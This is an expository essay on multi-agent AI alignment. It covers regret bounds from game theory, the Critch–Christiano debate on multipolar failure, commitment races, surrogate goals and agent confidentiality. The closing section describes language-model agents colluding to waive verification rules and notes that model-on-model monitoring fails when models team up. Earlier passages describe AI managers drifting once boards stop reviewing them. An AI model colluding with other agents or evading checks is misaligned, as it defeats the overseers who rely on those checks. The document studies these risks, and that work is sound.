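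The first of these gaps can be large even when each agent makes only small mistakes. Suppose that two agents each choose between A, B and C. If both choose A, each gets 100. If only one chooses A, it gets 1 and the other gets nothing. If both choose B, each gets 0.9. Any other outcome gives both nothing. A is always the best choice, so the only Nash equilibrium gives both agents 100. But if both choose B, each gets 90% of the most it could get against the other's choice, and their average welfare is 0.9. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such games exist for any error rate above zero, but they add that many games are much more robust to small mistakes.

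If the ratios $r^i$ differ, no single conversion works. The theorem uses a compromise value $r^*$ between the smallest and largest ratio, and the remainder corrects for the differences:

$$R(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{m}^i - r^* m^i)\big(u^i_\nu(\hat{s}_\star) - u^i_\nu(\sigma)\big),$$

where $\hat{s}_\star$ is the principals' best outcome. The remainder vanishes, for a suitable $r^*$, if the ratios are all equal or if the agents' preferences are identical.

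For the two cars meeting on the autobahn, the ratio is 0.33 for car 1 and 0.98 for car 2. If $r^*$ is the total magnitude of the principals divided by that of the agents, which is 0.65, then the control term is 3.01 and the other two terms are 0.65 each. The theorem therefore limits the passengers' regret to 4.3. They lost 2.5, and even if both cars had taken the beachfront, they would have lost only 3.5.

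### Three pairs of agents in one prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma shows why these terms don't divide the actual loss. Two principals get 3 each, the best possible average, if both agents cooperate, and 1 each if both defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose each agent's payoffs are exactly those of its own principal. Both agents defect, each principal gets 1, and the regret is 2. Individual alignment is 1, so the control term is zero. The cooperation term is 2, which accounts for the whole loss, so the theorem is exact in this case.

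Now suppose that each agent gives both principals equal weight, so its payoff is the average of theirs. Each agent then gets 3 if both agents cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Cooperating is better whatever the other agent does, so both cooperate and the regret is zero. But each agent's payoffs correlate at only 0.39 with its own principal's. Individual alignment is about 0.45, and the control term is about 8.5, although no pair of agents could cause these principals a loss of more than 2.

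A third pair of agents likes to defect. Each gets 1 from its own defection and −1 from its own cooperation, and doesn't care what happens to anyone else. These payoffs also have a correlation of 0.39 with the principal's, because defecting tends to raise the principal's payoff. Individual alignment and the control term are therefore the same as for the even-handed agents. But both agents defect, so the principals lose 2.

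| | Selfish for the principal | Even-handed | Fond of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Collective alignment | 0.08 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Control term | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Cooperation term | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit from the theorem | 2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Actual welfare regret | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The even-handed and the defection-loving agents differ from their principals by the same amount but in different directions. The even-handed agents care about the other principal as well as their own, which removes the cooperation failure that loyal agents would have had. Individual alignment measures only the amount, so the theorem's limit has to hold for the worst direction. A sharper inequality in the first step of the proof would lower the limit from 8.5 to about 6, but no inequality that uses only individual alignment scores could bring it below 2, because the defection-loving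 agents cause a loss of 2.

The selfish agents and the agents who like to defect produce the same outcome, but the theorem attributes the loss to cooperation for the selfish agents and to control for the others. This seems right, because the selfish agents could gain from a binding agreement. The agents who like to defect already get the best outcome by their own payoffs, so making them better at cooperating would achieve nothing.

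The theorem thus limits the loss in the worst case, and the actual loss can be anywhere below that limit. If we try to split the actual loss by fixing one failure at a time, the result depends on which we fix first. For the two cars, correcting car 1's goals first recovers the whole loss of 2.5, so all of it looks like a control failure. Introducing a shared coin toss first recovers 1.5, which leaves only 1 for control. Averaging the two orders would assign 1.75 to control and 0.75 to cooperation, but averaging is only a convention. When the failures cancel, as they do for the even-handed agents, there is no loss to divide.

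### Calibration

Agents can share their principals' preferences exactly, cooperate perfectly and still miss the outcome with the highest average payoff for the principals. Suppose two agents choose together between outcome X, which gives their principals 10 and 1, and outcome Y, which gives them 2 and 4. The principals' average payoff is 5.5 under X and 3 under Y.

Agent 2 has the same payoffs as its principal. Agent 1's payoffs are a tenth of its principal's, at 1 for X and 0.2 for Y. Both agents have an individual alignment of 1, because dividing every payoff by ten doesn't change any preference. But the agents' total is 2 for X and 4.2 for Y. If they maximise their total welfare, they choose Y, and the principals' average payoff is 2.5 below the best available.

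| | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principals' average | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Y** | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 2.1 |

Y is still Pareto optimal, since moving to X would make principal 2 worse off. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the principals always get a Pareto-optimal outcome if all the agents are perfectly capable, individually and collectively, and perfectly aligned with their principals. The principals get the highest average only if the agents' magnitudes are also in the same proportions as the principals' magnitudes. In this example, the ratios are 10 and 1, and the remainder $R$ is at least 3.6 for every permitted $r^*$.

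The scale of an AI system's payoffs has no obvious meaning, since the system may have no welfare. Sourbut and colleagues suggest inferring it from how the agents trade off one principal's gains against another's when they cooperate. Apart from some edge cases, a Pareto-optimal outcome maximises total welfare for some set of weights on the players, so choosing a particular outcome implies particular weights. In the example, the agents choose Y whenever they give principal 1's payoffs less than three eighths of the weight they give principal 2's. The weights could come from the principals' instructions, exchange rates between goods or what each side's resources can produce, and none of these has to be fair.

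Calling Y a loss of 2.5 also assumes that a point is worth the same to both principals. Someone who cared most about the worse-off principal would prefer Y, where the lower payoff is 2 instead of 1. Later work has the same problem. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) measures an AI delegate's divergence by subtracting its principal's welfare from the delegate's own objective. Both must be on a common scale, or the difference might reflect only the choice of scale. *The Axiom of Consent* likewise permits summing losses across agents only if those losses have been declared comparable. Neither condition specifies how to compare two people's payoffs, and a principal who benefits from a large weight has no reason to propose a smaller one.

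### Simulated games

An upper bound on the regret doesn't show how large it usually is, so Sourbut and colleagues generated random games and recorded the principals' average welfare. They varied each measure from 0 to 1 while holding the other three at 0.9, and drew 25 games at each step, with about ten outcomes per game.

The researchers built each game by drawing random payoffs for the principals and adjusting them to get the required collective alignment. They then drew payoffs for the agents and adjusted these to get the required individual alignment. They set the agents' capabilities themselves rather than simulating agents that learned or planned. They then picked out the outcomes that gave the agents a level of welfare consistent with those capabilities, and averaged the principals' welfare over those outcomes. They left out randomised strategies because no existing method could find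 all the approximate equilibria in large games that allow them.

The principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to coordination being easy in a small game. (As evidence, they cite the "gentler slope" for individual alignment, but that would support the opposite conclusion, so they probably meant individual capability.) Low collective alignment also limited the principals' welfare when everything else went well.

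Welfare still depended on each measure in much the same way when the exercise was repeated with games of about 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes, and with the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1. But the theorem's limit was further from the results in larger games and when the fixed measures were low. The effect of game size matters in practice because a real negotiation may have far more than 1,000 possible outcomes.

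A separate simulation of 100,000 games held the calibration ratios fixed to show how the principals' regret varied with the agents' regret and total misalignment. When the ratios were unequal, some principals lost welfare even with no misalignment and no agent regret. The worst games came fairly close to the theorem's limit, so the limit is not equally loose everywhere.

The finding that alignment matters more is weaker than it may sound, because it comes from games with random payoffs. These have none of the structure of a price war or an arms race, in which the parties gain a lot by cooperating but each is strongly tempted not to. In the prisoner's dilemma above, replacing even-handed agents with selfish ones improves individual alignment from 0.45 to 1 but leaves the principals worse off by 2. An average over random games could show that alignment helps even if it hurts the principals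 in many of them.

### Estimating the measures from behaviour

So far the payoffs of every outcome have been known. Sourbut and colleagues also asked what an observer could infer from a sample of outcomes and the principals' and agents' payoffs at each. Alignment is fairly easy to estimate, because the observer can compare the two sets of payoffs across the sample.

Capability is harder to measure because it depends on what the agents could have achieved. If they always play equally well, an observer may never see better or worse outcomes to compare. An observer who only sees the agents act together also learns little about how they would do alone, and vice versa.

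The researchers get around this by assuming that no payoff is negative and that the observer sees the agents acting both alone and together. Collective capability is then at most the lowest average welfare that the agents reach together divided by the highest:

$$\mathrm{CC} \leq \frac{\min w(s)}{\max w(s)}.$$

To estimate individual capability, the observer divides an agent's payoff by the best payoff seen for that agent when the others behaved the same way, and takes the lowest such ratio. Both estimates are upper limits that hold as the sample becomes very large.

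These estimates can be well above the truth. Suppose the selfish agents in the prisoner's dilemma sometimes both cooperate, which gives an average welfare of 3, and sometimes only one cooperates, which gives 2.5. By the definition, their collective capability is 0.75, since average welfare is always at least three quarters of the way from 1 to 3. The estimate is 2.5/3, or 0.83. Adding 10 to every payoff changes nobody's preferences and leaves collective capability at 0.75, but it raises the estimate to 12.5/13, or 0.96. An observer who doesn't know the natural zero of the payoffs could conclude that mediocre cooperators are almost perfect.

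In tests on 100 random games with 10 to 10,000 outcomes, Sourbut and colleagues found alignment far easier to estimate than capability. Even alignment would be difficult to measure in deployed systems, because nobody has a table of a language model's payoffs, and the model's choices may not fit any consistent set of them. Inferring the payoffs from those choices would require knowing how capable the model was, because a poor choice could reflect either a different goal or a mistake.

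### Extensions and other measures

Sourbut and colleagues say that practical use requires better methods of inference. They also suggest extending the model to principals who can act for themselves, to principals who share an agent or have several agents, and to Markov games, in which agents act repeatedly and their actions change the situation. The theorem covers a single round of choices, although many multi-stage games can be rewritten in that form by treating each complete plan as one strategy.

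*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) uses a different measure for a related question, scoring a whole population by how much its members' goals conflict on particular issues. In its simulations, misalignment was highest when the agents were evenly divided between goals, and it fell as more of them adopted the same one. The measure is closest to collective alignment, but it doesn't distinguish the agents from the people they act for, so a population of agents that all shared one goal would score as perfectly aligned even if no principal had that goal.

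Experiments often record only the total loss. *Worse Together* (2026) finds that, across four environments, teams in which each user has a separate agent often do worse than a single coordinator that serves everyone. The causes included declining participation, unfinished work and users' requests that never reached the agent or had no effect on it. A request that has no effect on a user's own agent looks like a control failure, while declining participation could be a failure of control or of cooperation. The paper describes misalignment in such teams as largely unexplored.

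*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* separates the loss into one term for what goes missing when a system translates its principal's mandate into intentions and policy, and another for coordination between agents. But the paper argues that coordination failure and the principal's lack of information about the agents are not separate problems. This doesn't contradict Sourbut and colleagues' proof of independence, which concerns the combinations of scores that are possible in some game. In the prisoner's dilemma, replacing selfish agents with even-handed ones lowers individual alignment from 1 to 0.45 and raises collective alignment from 0.08 to 1.

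## Whether perfectly aligned agents can still bring about collective disaster

In the prisoner's dilemma above, two agents with exactly their principals' preferences left each principal with 1 point instead of 3. Sourbut and colleagues prove (Lemma 2) that such a loss can be almost as large as the game allows, even in a game with two agents, two strategies each, only one Nash equilibrium, and perfect individual alignment and capability. A prisoner's dilemma with extreme payoffs is enough to show this.

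| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 99, 99 | 0, 100 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other agent does, defecting gains an agent's principal exactly 1 point. Two loyal agents therefore both defect, and each principal gets 1 point instead of the 99 they would have got if both agents had cooperated. Moving the payoff for mutual cooperation closer to 100 and the payoff for mutual defection closer to 0 brings the loss as close to total as you like.

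Lemma 4 rules out conflict between the two sides as a general explanation, though it might explain the result in this table, where their payoffs are almost uncorrelated and the agents' collective alignment is only 0.29. The proof uses the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. In the usual version, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a value from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays them in full. Otherwise, it pays both owners the lower claim, plus 2 for the owner who made it and minus 2 for the other.

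Suppose a loyal agent files each claim. If the other agent claims 100, the best claim is 99, which pays 101. If the other agent claims 99, the best claim is 98, and the same reasoning continues down to 2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2, although each would have received 100 if both had claimed 100.

Yet the two owners have almost the same preferences, since both want the lower claim to be high. Their payments never differ by more than 4, and the agents' collective alignment is about 0.92. If the airline accepts claims up to 1,000, collective alignment rises to 0.99, and each owner still gets 2. By Lemma 4, as the number of strategies grows, the agents' preferences can become almost identical while the share of welfare that the principals lose approaches 100%.

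Both lemmas are existence proofs, so they don't show how common such games are. The prisoner's dilemma is one of the 144 two-player, two-strategy games, so if payoffs were random, agents would meet it about 0.7% of the time. Payoffs in price wars and arms races aren't random, so that figure doesn't apply to them. The lemmas also measure the loss as a share of what was at stake, so a large loss by this measure can be small in absolute terms, as in the airline example, where only the value of a suitcase is at stake. The loss in the traveller's dilemma also depends on agents pursuing very small gains. If both agents claim 100, each already gets 99% of what its best response would earn, so agents that forgo the last 1% can avoid the whole loss.

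The agents in these games also cannot make a deal. In a footnote, Sourbut and colleagues say that defecting is the only option in a true prisoner's dilemma, but that agents with better cooperative capabilities would not have been in one. The dispute about real AI systems is largely about whether loyal and capable agents would have those capabilities.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how humanity might die out without any single person or AI system causing it. In its main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back lose business. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, replace their remaining staff and sell people many cheap goods. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them.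 Regulators fall behind, and nobody can build a legal case against companies that make consumers better off. By the time people agree that the companies have the wrong objectives, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. It ends the same way each time, because the competitive pressure to produce is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains that market structure and the roles within it account for the outcome better than the conduct of particular firms. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI might then change little.

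In another of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and its country retaliates. The result is the same whether a machine responds automatically or a human officer follows standing orders. The false alarm is an accident, but it kills everyone only because both countries rely on threats.

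Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued for studying bargaining failures between powerful AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a disaster that could happen without a war or a malfunction. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part, so people lose influence as AI takes over these roles. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in the others. For example, a company with economic power can also influence politics.

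### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, that an AI is intent aligned if it is trying to do what you want. He accepted that AI could go badly in other ways. But in a public exchange with Critch, he objected that the companies in the production web are simply misaligned, since their shareholders end up with nothing and then die. He argued that a company with an aligned AI manager would also automate, join the same trading network and produce as efficiently as possible, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as the companies in the story work to build factories. Its manager would also tell the board what was coming.

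Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, the boards stop meeting regularly with their AI managers to review their work because the reviews slow the company down. A manager may warn that it will drift from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would slow down too, but they never reach an agreement. Christiano replied that an AI that drifts from its users' wishes whenever they stop checking is a central example of misalignment.

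Christiano's argument about perfectly aligned agents is stronger than Critch's. A board would lose nothing by skipping regular reviews if its agent were perfect, so a board that needs them has an imperfect agent. The agents in Critch's story are just good enough to deploy, and competition lowers that standard. This may well be the more likely case, but it combines a control failure with a cooperation failure.

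Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much competition hurts a company that spends money on people. Christiano imagined an economy that saves 99% of its income and an owner who saves 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. (If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the fall is closer to a third.) An owner whose share fell this slowly could still spend plenty on keeping people alive and well. Critch thought that ruthless companies might have a larger advantage early on, and that small advantages could add up without alarming regulators.

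Critch also suggested that the production-focused parts of rival societies might cooperate better than the societies themselves do. Christiano could not see why. An American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold it, and an agent loyal to American interests would also sell it.

Beyond the production web, Christiano's side argues that a capable agent that serves its principal would help the principal negotiate, check a rival's promises and make binding promises. Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that people could even ask an aligned but uncooperative AI to design a cooperative one. Carl Shulman pointed out that a few governments control most of the relevant resources and have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn these governments' leaders of an approaching catastrophe,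 but conceded that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised the same objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025. He doubted that people would lose control in the way the paper describes if developers could align each system with its users at little extra cost. He was more worried that some people would use aligned AI to seize power from others. Another commenter imagined a slower decline in which everyone has a loyal AI but most resources go into defending people from one another's systems.

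If Christiano is right, any remaining disaster is one the principals chose. Whether loyal agents can always offer them something better depends on why rational parties fail to reach agreements.

### Why rational parties fight

The political scientist James Fearon examined why rational states go to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so there should always be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose that A and B dispute something worth 100, that A would win a war 60% of the time, and that war would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. Fearon identified three reasons why rational states might still fight, and we can check whether each applies to perfectly loyal agents.

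Private information can lead even perfectly aligned agents into war. Suppose A's agent doesn't know whether B is weak, in which case A would win 80% of the time, or strong, in which case A would win only 40%. A weak B would accept 10 out of 100 rather than fight, while a strong B would hold out for 50. A's agent can demand 50, which B will accept whether weak or strong. Or it can demand 90, which only a weak B will accept, and get an expected 30 from fighting a strong one. If there is a 70% chance that B is weak, the higher demand is worth $0.7 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 30 = 72$ to A, compared with 50 for the lower one. A perfectly loyal and rational agent therefore demands 90, and there is a war 30% of the time. B's agent can't prevent it by saying that B is strong, because a weak B's agent would say the same.

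Verification would solve this. If A's agent could inspect B's forces, it would ask a strong B for 50 and a weak B for 90, and A's expected payoff would rise to 78. A strong B would lose nothing by allowing inspection, and a B that refused would reveal that it was weak. Christiano's reply works here as long as inspection is harmless. But some weapons and defences work only if the rival does not understand them, and a loyal agent may be right to keep those secret.

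Fearon's second cause is that rivals may be unable to commit. Suppose that A and B dispute a resource that yields 100 a year for two years, and that whoever wins a war this year keeps all of it. A would win 70% of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, so a war now has an expected value of 120 to A and 40 to B. Next year, B will be so strong that A could keep only 10. Even if B gives up the whole 100 this year, A gets only 110 from peace, so A's loyal agent attacks. Both sides would do better than in a war if B could also commit to leaving A 30 next year, because A would then get 130 and B 70.

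AI systems might be able to make such promises where states cannot. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. If B's agent could do this, the war would not happen.

Fearon's third cause is indivisible stakes, which the parties cannot split, such as a throne. He did not consider this a strong explanation because the parties can usually compensate each other or take turns. They can also draw lots, but something has to enforce the result, as with the two cars' coin toss, so this is again a commitment problem.

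If loyal agents can verify each other's claims and make binding commitments, Fearon's causes of war therefore give them much less reason to fight. But both abilities also have military and commercial uses. Clifton's agenda notes that technology that makes an AI's promises credible can also make its threats credible.

### Commitment races

An agent that can bind itself may want to do so before its rival does. Daniel Kokotajlo named this problem the commitment race in 2019. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same.

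Suppose each AI can demand 60 or 40 out of 100. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 equally. If both demand 60, they fight and get nothing.

| | AI 2 demands 60 | AI 2 demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI 1 demands 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **AI 1 demands 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

An AI that sees its rival locked into demanding 60 out of 100 does best to accept 40. Each AI therefore has an incentive to commit first and visibly, and one that waits may end up with the smaller share.

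If the two sides choose without seeing each other's choice, then in the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each demands 60 one time in five, and they fight 4% of the time. If the possible demands are 80 and 20 instead, each demands 80 three times in five, and they fight 36% of the time. Fights are rarer when they are more destructive. For example, if each side also loses another 100 when both demand 60, they fight in only about one game in 225. That is somewhat reassuring, but it may still be too often if the stakes are high enough.

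These figures assume that each AI correctly predicts how often the other will make the high demand. If each is confident that the other will back down, they fight every time, even though both act loyally on what they believe. DiGiovanni argues that even advanced AIs might fail to agree on how to divide what they are bargaining over, and that it is unclear whether progress in other abilities will bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining.

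Kosoy suggests asking the AI to design a better method, but this can't help once the demands are locked in. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably adopt, without anyone's help, agreements that limit the damage, but not with overwhelming probability. AIs or the people supervising them might make crude commitments too early and rule out better ones.

Critch and Christiano's exchange also produced a version of the flash war along these lines. Military AIs that are aligned and good at most things, but bad at bargaining, convince their leaders in good faith that hair-trigger commitments are the best strategy. The leaders trust them because they have done well elsewhere. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems so incompetent, and he expected any AI with that much power to forecast the danger and report it. The disagreement is about how capable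 the AIs would be and how well leaders could judge that.

### Three meanings of "aligned"

People who disagree about whether aligned agents could cause a disaster often mean different things by "aligned". If it means that an agent obeys instructions, a disaster is clearly possible. A system ordered to retaliate against any apparent attack can follow that order perfectly by responding to a false alarm. An obedient agent may even foresee the catastrophe and cause it anyway, because nobody told it not to.

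Christiano's definition is closer to an agent that serves its principal's interests. Such an agent would warn its principal about a dangerous order and look for a settlement. This rules out most versions of the production web, because shareholders don't want to die. Disaster is still possible if the agents can't safely reveal what they know, can't make binding commitments, or make them too soon. A's principal would accept the 30% risk of war in the example above, knowing the odds. In that sense A chose the risk, but B did not, and neither chose to be unable to verify the other's strength.

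Aligning an agent with its principal also does not protect other people. If a few people use loyal AI agents to take control of a country, those agents are still aligned with them. A loyal agent can tell a worker that her employer no longer needs her, but it can't give her bargaining power. *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore hardest to rebut where it concerns people who have little to offer in exchange for a share of the wealth.

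"Aligned" can also mean that the agents share impartial values, giving everyone's interests the same weight. This removes the temptation to gain at another principal's expense. In the traveller's dilemma, an agent that cares only about the average payment can never do better than to claim 100. Both agents could still get stuck at 2, because neither can raise the average alone, but one message between them should fix that. Different beliefs, for instance about whether an alarm is real, could cause more serious trouble. Impartial agents may also disagree about what is good for everyone, and Lemma 4 shows that even slight differences in preferences can be very harmful.

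But rivals have little reason to choose impartial agents. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, an impartial agent cooperates even with a selfish opponent, so its principal gets 0 and the opponent's principal gets 100. Each principal gets 99 if both appoint impartial agents and 1 if both appoint selfish ones. Like the owners who chose aggressive managers, the principals therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose their agents, with the same payoffs as the original.

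## Whether better control makes cooperation harder, and the reverse

A developer who makes an agent more loyal to its principal may also change how well it cooperates with other agents. This is consistent with the proof by Sourbut and colleagues that their four measures are independent (Proposition 1), because they compare different games, while a developer usually has to work within one.

The proof varies a capability score by keeping the game fixed and changing how the agents play it. It varies individual alignment by changing the principals' payoffs and keeping the agents' payoffs fixed. It varies collective alignment by changing the agents' payoffs, then adjusting the principals' payoffs to keep individual alignment constant. Both alignment changes therefore involve giving the principals new preferences, which a developer can't do by retraining an agent.

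Once the principals' preferences are fixed, the two kinds of alignment constrain each other. Think of each player's normalised payoffs as an arrow of length 1. With the Euclidean norm, an agent whose arrow is at an angle $\theta$ to its principal's has an individual alignment of $1 - \sin(\theta/2)$. For two agents of equal magnitude, the same formula gives collective alignment if we use the angle $\phi$ between the agents. If the principals' arrows are $\hat{\phi}$ apart, then

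$$\phi \geq \hat{\phi} - \theta_1 - \theta_2.$$

If both agents are perfectly loyal, the angle between their preferences is the same as the angle between their principals' preferences. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that angle is 134 degrees, and the agents' collective alignment can't exceed 0.08 unless at least one agent's preferences differ from its principal's.

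### Losing a useful even-handedness

Two even-handed agents both cooperate in that prisoner's dilemma, and two loyal agents both defect. For the cases in between, suppose each agent gives weight $w$ to the other principal's payoff and $1 - w$ to its own principal's. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth $5(1 - w)$, so the agent defects when $w$ is below 0.4. If the other agent defects, cooperating is worth $5w$ and defecting is worth 1, so the agent defects when $w$ is below 0.2.

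| Weight on the other principal | Individual alignment | Equilibrium without randomising | Principals' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.45 to 0.64 | Both cooperate | 3 |
| 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.64 to 0.89 | One cooperates and one defects | 2.5 |
| 0.2 to 0 | 0.89 to 1 | Both defect | 1 |

A developer who tracked only how well each agent was aligned with its own principal would see steady progress while the principals became worse off. Each principal would still gain by being the only one to switch to a loyal agent.

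Legal duties could push in the same direction. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that developers should train agents to be loyal to the principal except where loyalty would break the law, and describes loyalty as putting the principal's benefit above all else. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses a presumption of disloyalty, which an agent would have to rebut by explaining how its actions promote the user's interests. An even-handed agent that cooperated in a one-off prisoner's dilemma could not give that explanation, because defecting would have been better for its own principal whatever the other side did.

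Repeated dealings reduce the conflict, since a loyal agent may cooperate so that the other side keeps cooperating. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes agents built on a small language model and trained with a method called Advantage Alignment. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they earned almost the full cooperative payoff with copies of themselves and with an agent that always cooperated, but they defected against one that always defected. The loss of even-handedness should therefore matter most in one-off encounters where nobody can enforce a deal.

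A hired agent can commit its principal to cooperation as well as to a tough bargaining position. In *Disputing Through Agents*, Gilson and Mnookin suggested that clients who don't trust each other could commit to cooperative litigation by choosing lawyers with reputations for cooperation. *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* contrasts this idea with the dominant view that lawyers prolong disputes at their clients' expense. As with Schelling's bargaining agents, the commitment works only if the client can't easily change the lawyer's instructions.

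### Keeping a principal's secrets

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that negotiate for people, takes its standards from agency law. One is confidentiality: the agent must not reveal its principal's sensitive facts, strategic weaknesses or worst acceptable terms. But a rival may need some of this information to check a claim.

Whether secrecy helps depends on what the rival already believes. In the earlier dispute over something worth 100, A's agent put the chance that B was weak at 70% and demanded 90, which meant war if B was strong. Secrecy gained B nothing, because a weak B got 10, the same as if its weakness had been public. If A's agent puts the chance of weakness at only 30%, demanding 90 is worth an average of 48 to A, so it demands 50 instead, which B accepts whether it is weak or strong. Secrecy then gains a weak B 40 without causing a war.

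A blanket rule against disclosure treats these two cases alike. A rule that covers only weaknesses doesn't work either if rivals can verify strength, because a weak B's silence would then reveal its weakness.

Current methods also have trouble training agents to be selective about what they withhold. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that its methods for increasing loyalty reduced either leaks or unnecessary refusals only by increasing the other. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to protect information under pressure from the other side, which would make it more important to choose well what they protect.

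### A ban on changing goals

A sensible safety rule can also block a useful agreement. In an April 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. They want to prevent misalignment, but the ban also covers surrogate goals, which are harmless extra goals that draw threats away from what the principal values. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, the AI could not get approval to adopt a surrogate goal.

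DiGiovanni proposes an exception for cases where the new value is a surrogate goal and the AI can't check with humans. He thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. But the AI would have to judge both conditions itself when nobody could correct it, and a misaligned AI might claim that any goal it wanted was a surrogate goal. The exception might also apply too late, because according to the agenda, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments.

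Approving a narrow surrogate goal in advance would avoid both problems. DiGiovanni notes that an agent could change only how it responds to threats, so it might not need new values. A ban on new values might allow that change, depending on the ban's wording.

A surrogate goal counts as a departure from the principal's preferences when measured by individual alignment, even if the principal asked for it. The practical risk is that the agent will pursue the goal when nobody is making a threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) introduces four ways of giving language models such goals and includes scenarios without threats to check for this.

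*intent alignment should not be the goal for agi x risk*, an essay on catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues that work on aligning each AI with its own user takes resources from aligning AI with society, and could make that task harder if powerful loyal agents arrive first. It proposes instead to build the results of human-run conflict resolution into AI systems, and cites the well-developed institutions of the United States. Rival states have no shared institution with comparable authority, so the proposal is weakest for some of the most dangerous rivalries.

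### Agents that can bind their principals

An agent that can make binding promises can commit its principal to a deal the principal would have refused. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* therefore checks that agents take binding steps only within their authority and ask before going beyond it. To succeed, an agent must reach a deal if its mandate allows one and walk away if it doesn't, without being disloyal to its principal, exceeding its authority or breaching confidentiality. A high rate of agreement doesn't show that agents met any of these conditions.

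Letting principals revoke their agents' commitments would limit the damage from mistakes but weaken the commitments. In the earlier example, two AIs can each demand 60 or 40 out of 100. If everyone knows that AI 1's principal will back down when the demands clash, AI 2 can demand 60 and leave principal 1 with 40. DiGiovanni describes the same problem without a human in the loop. An AI could promise to drop its demand if it discovers an incompatible one, but it may refuse to make that promise because it expects rivals to exploit it.

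A principal could instead set limits in advance and give up the right to revoke any promise the agent makes within them. A rival that could see the limits could then rely on those promises. But it might also learn the worst terms the principal would accept.

### Collusion

Agents can use the same skills to cooperate on behalf of their principals and to collude against them. Suppose two agents check each other's work, and each can enforce a rule or waive it. Each agent gets 1 if both enforce the rule and 3 if both waive it. If only one enforces it, that agent gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The principals get 3 each if both agents enforce the rule, 1 each if only one does, and nothing if neither does.

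Each agent does better by enforcing the rule, whatever the other does, so both enforce it if they can't cooperate. This is the best outcome for the principals. If the agents can cooperate, they both waive the rule. Better cooperation therefore lowers the upper limit on regret in Theorem 1 from 8.4 to 7.3 but raises the principals' actual loss from 0 to 3.

Some methods of controlling AI depend on the agents not cooperating. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) point out in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* that developers often use one model to check another, and that this fails mainly when the two models team up.

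Such collusion may be hard to undo. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that began to waive a verification rule they could not satisfy. The researchers saved each pair's history once collusion had formed, then resumed from that point after making changes such as removing the incentive or replacing one partner. Collusion continued without the incentive. The agents' memory sustained it, and part of that memory was often enough. Clearing the memory might therefore stop the collusion, but it would also remove the record that honest agents use to decide whom to trust.

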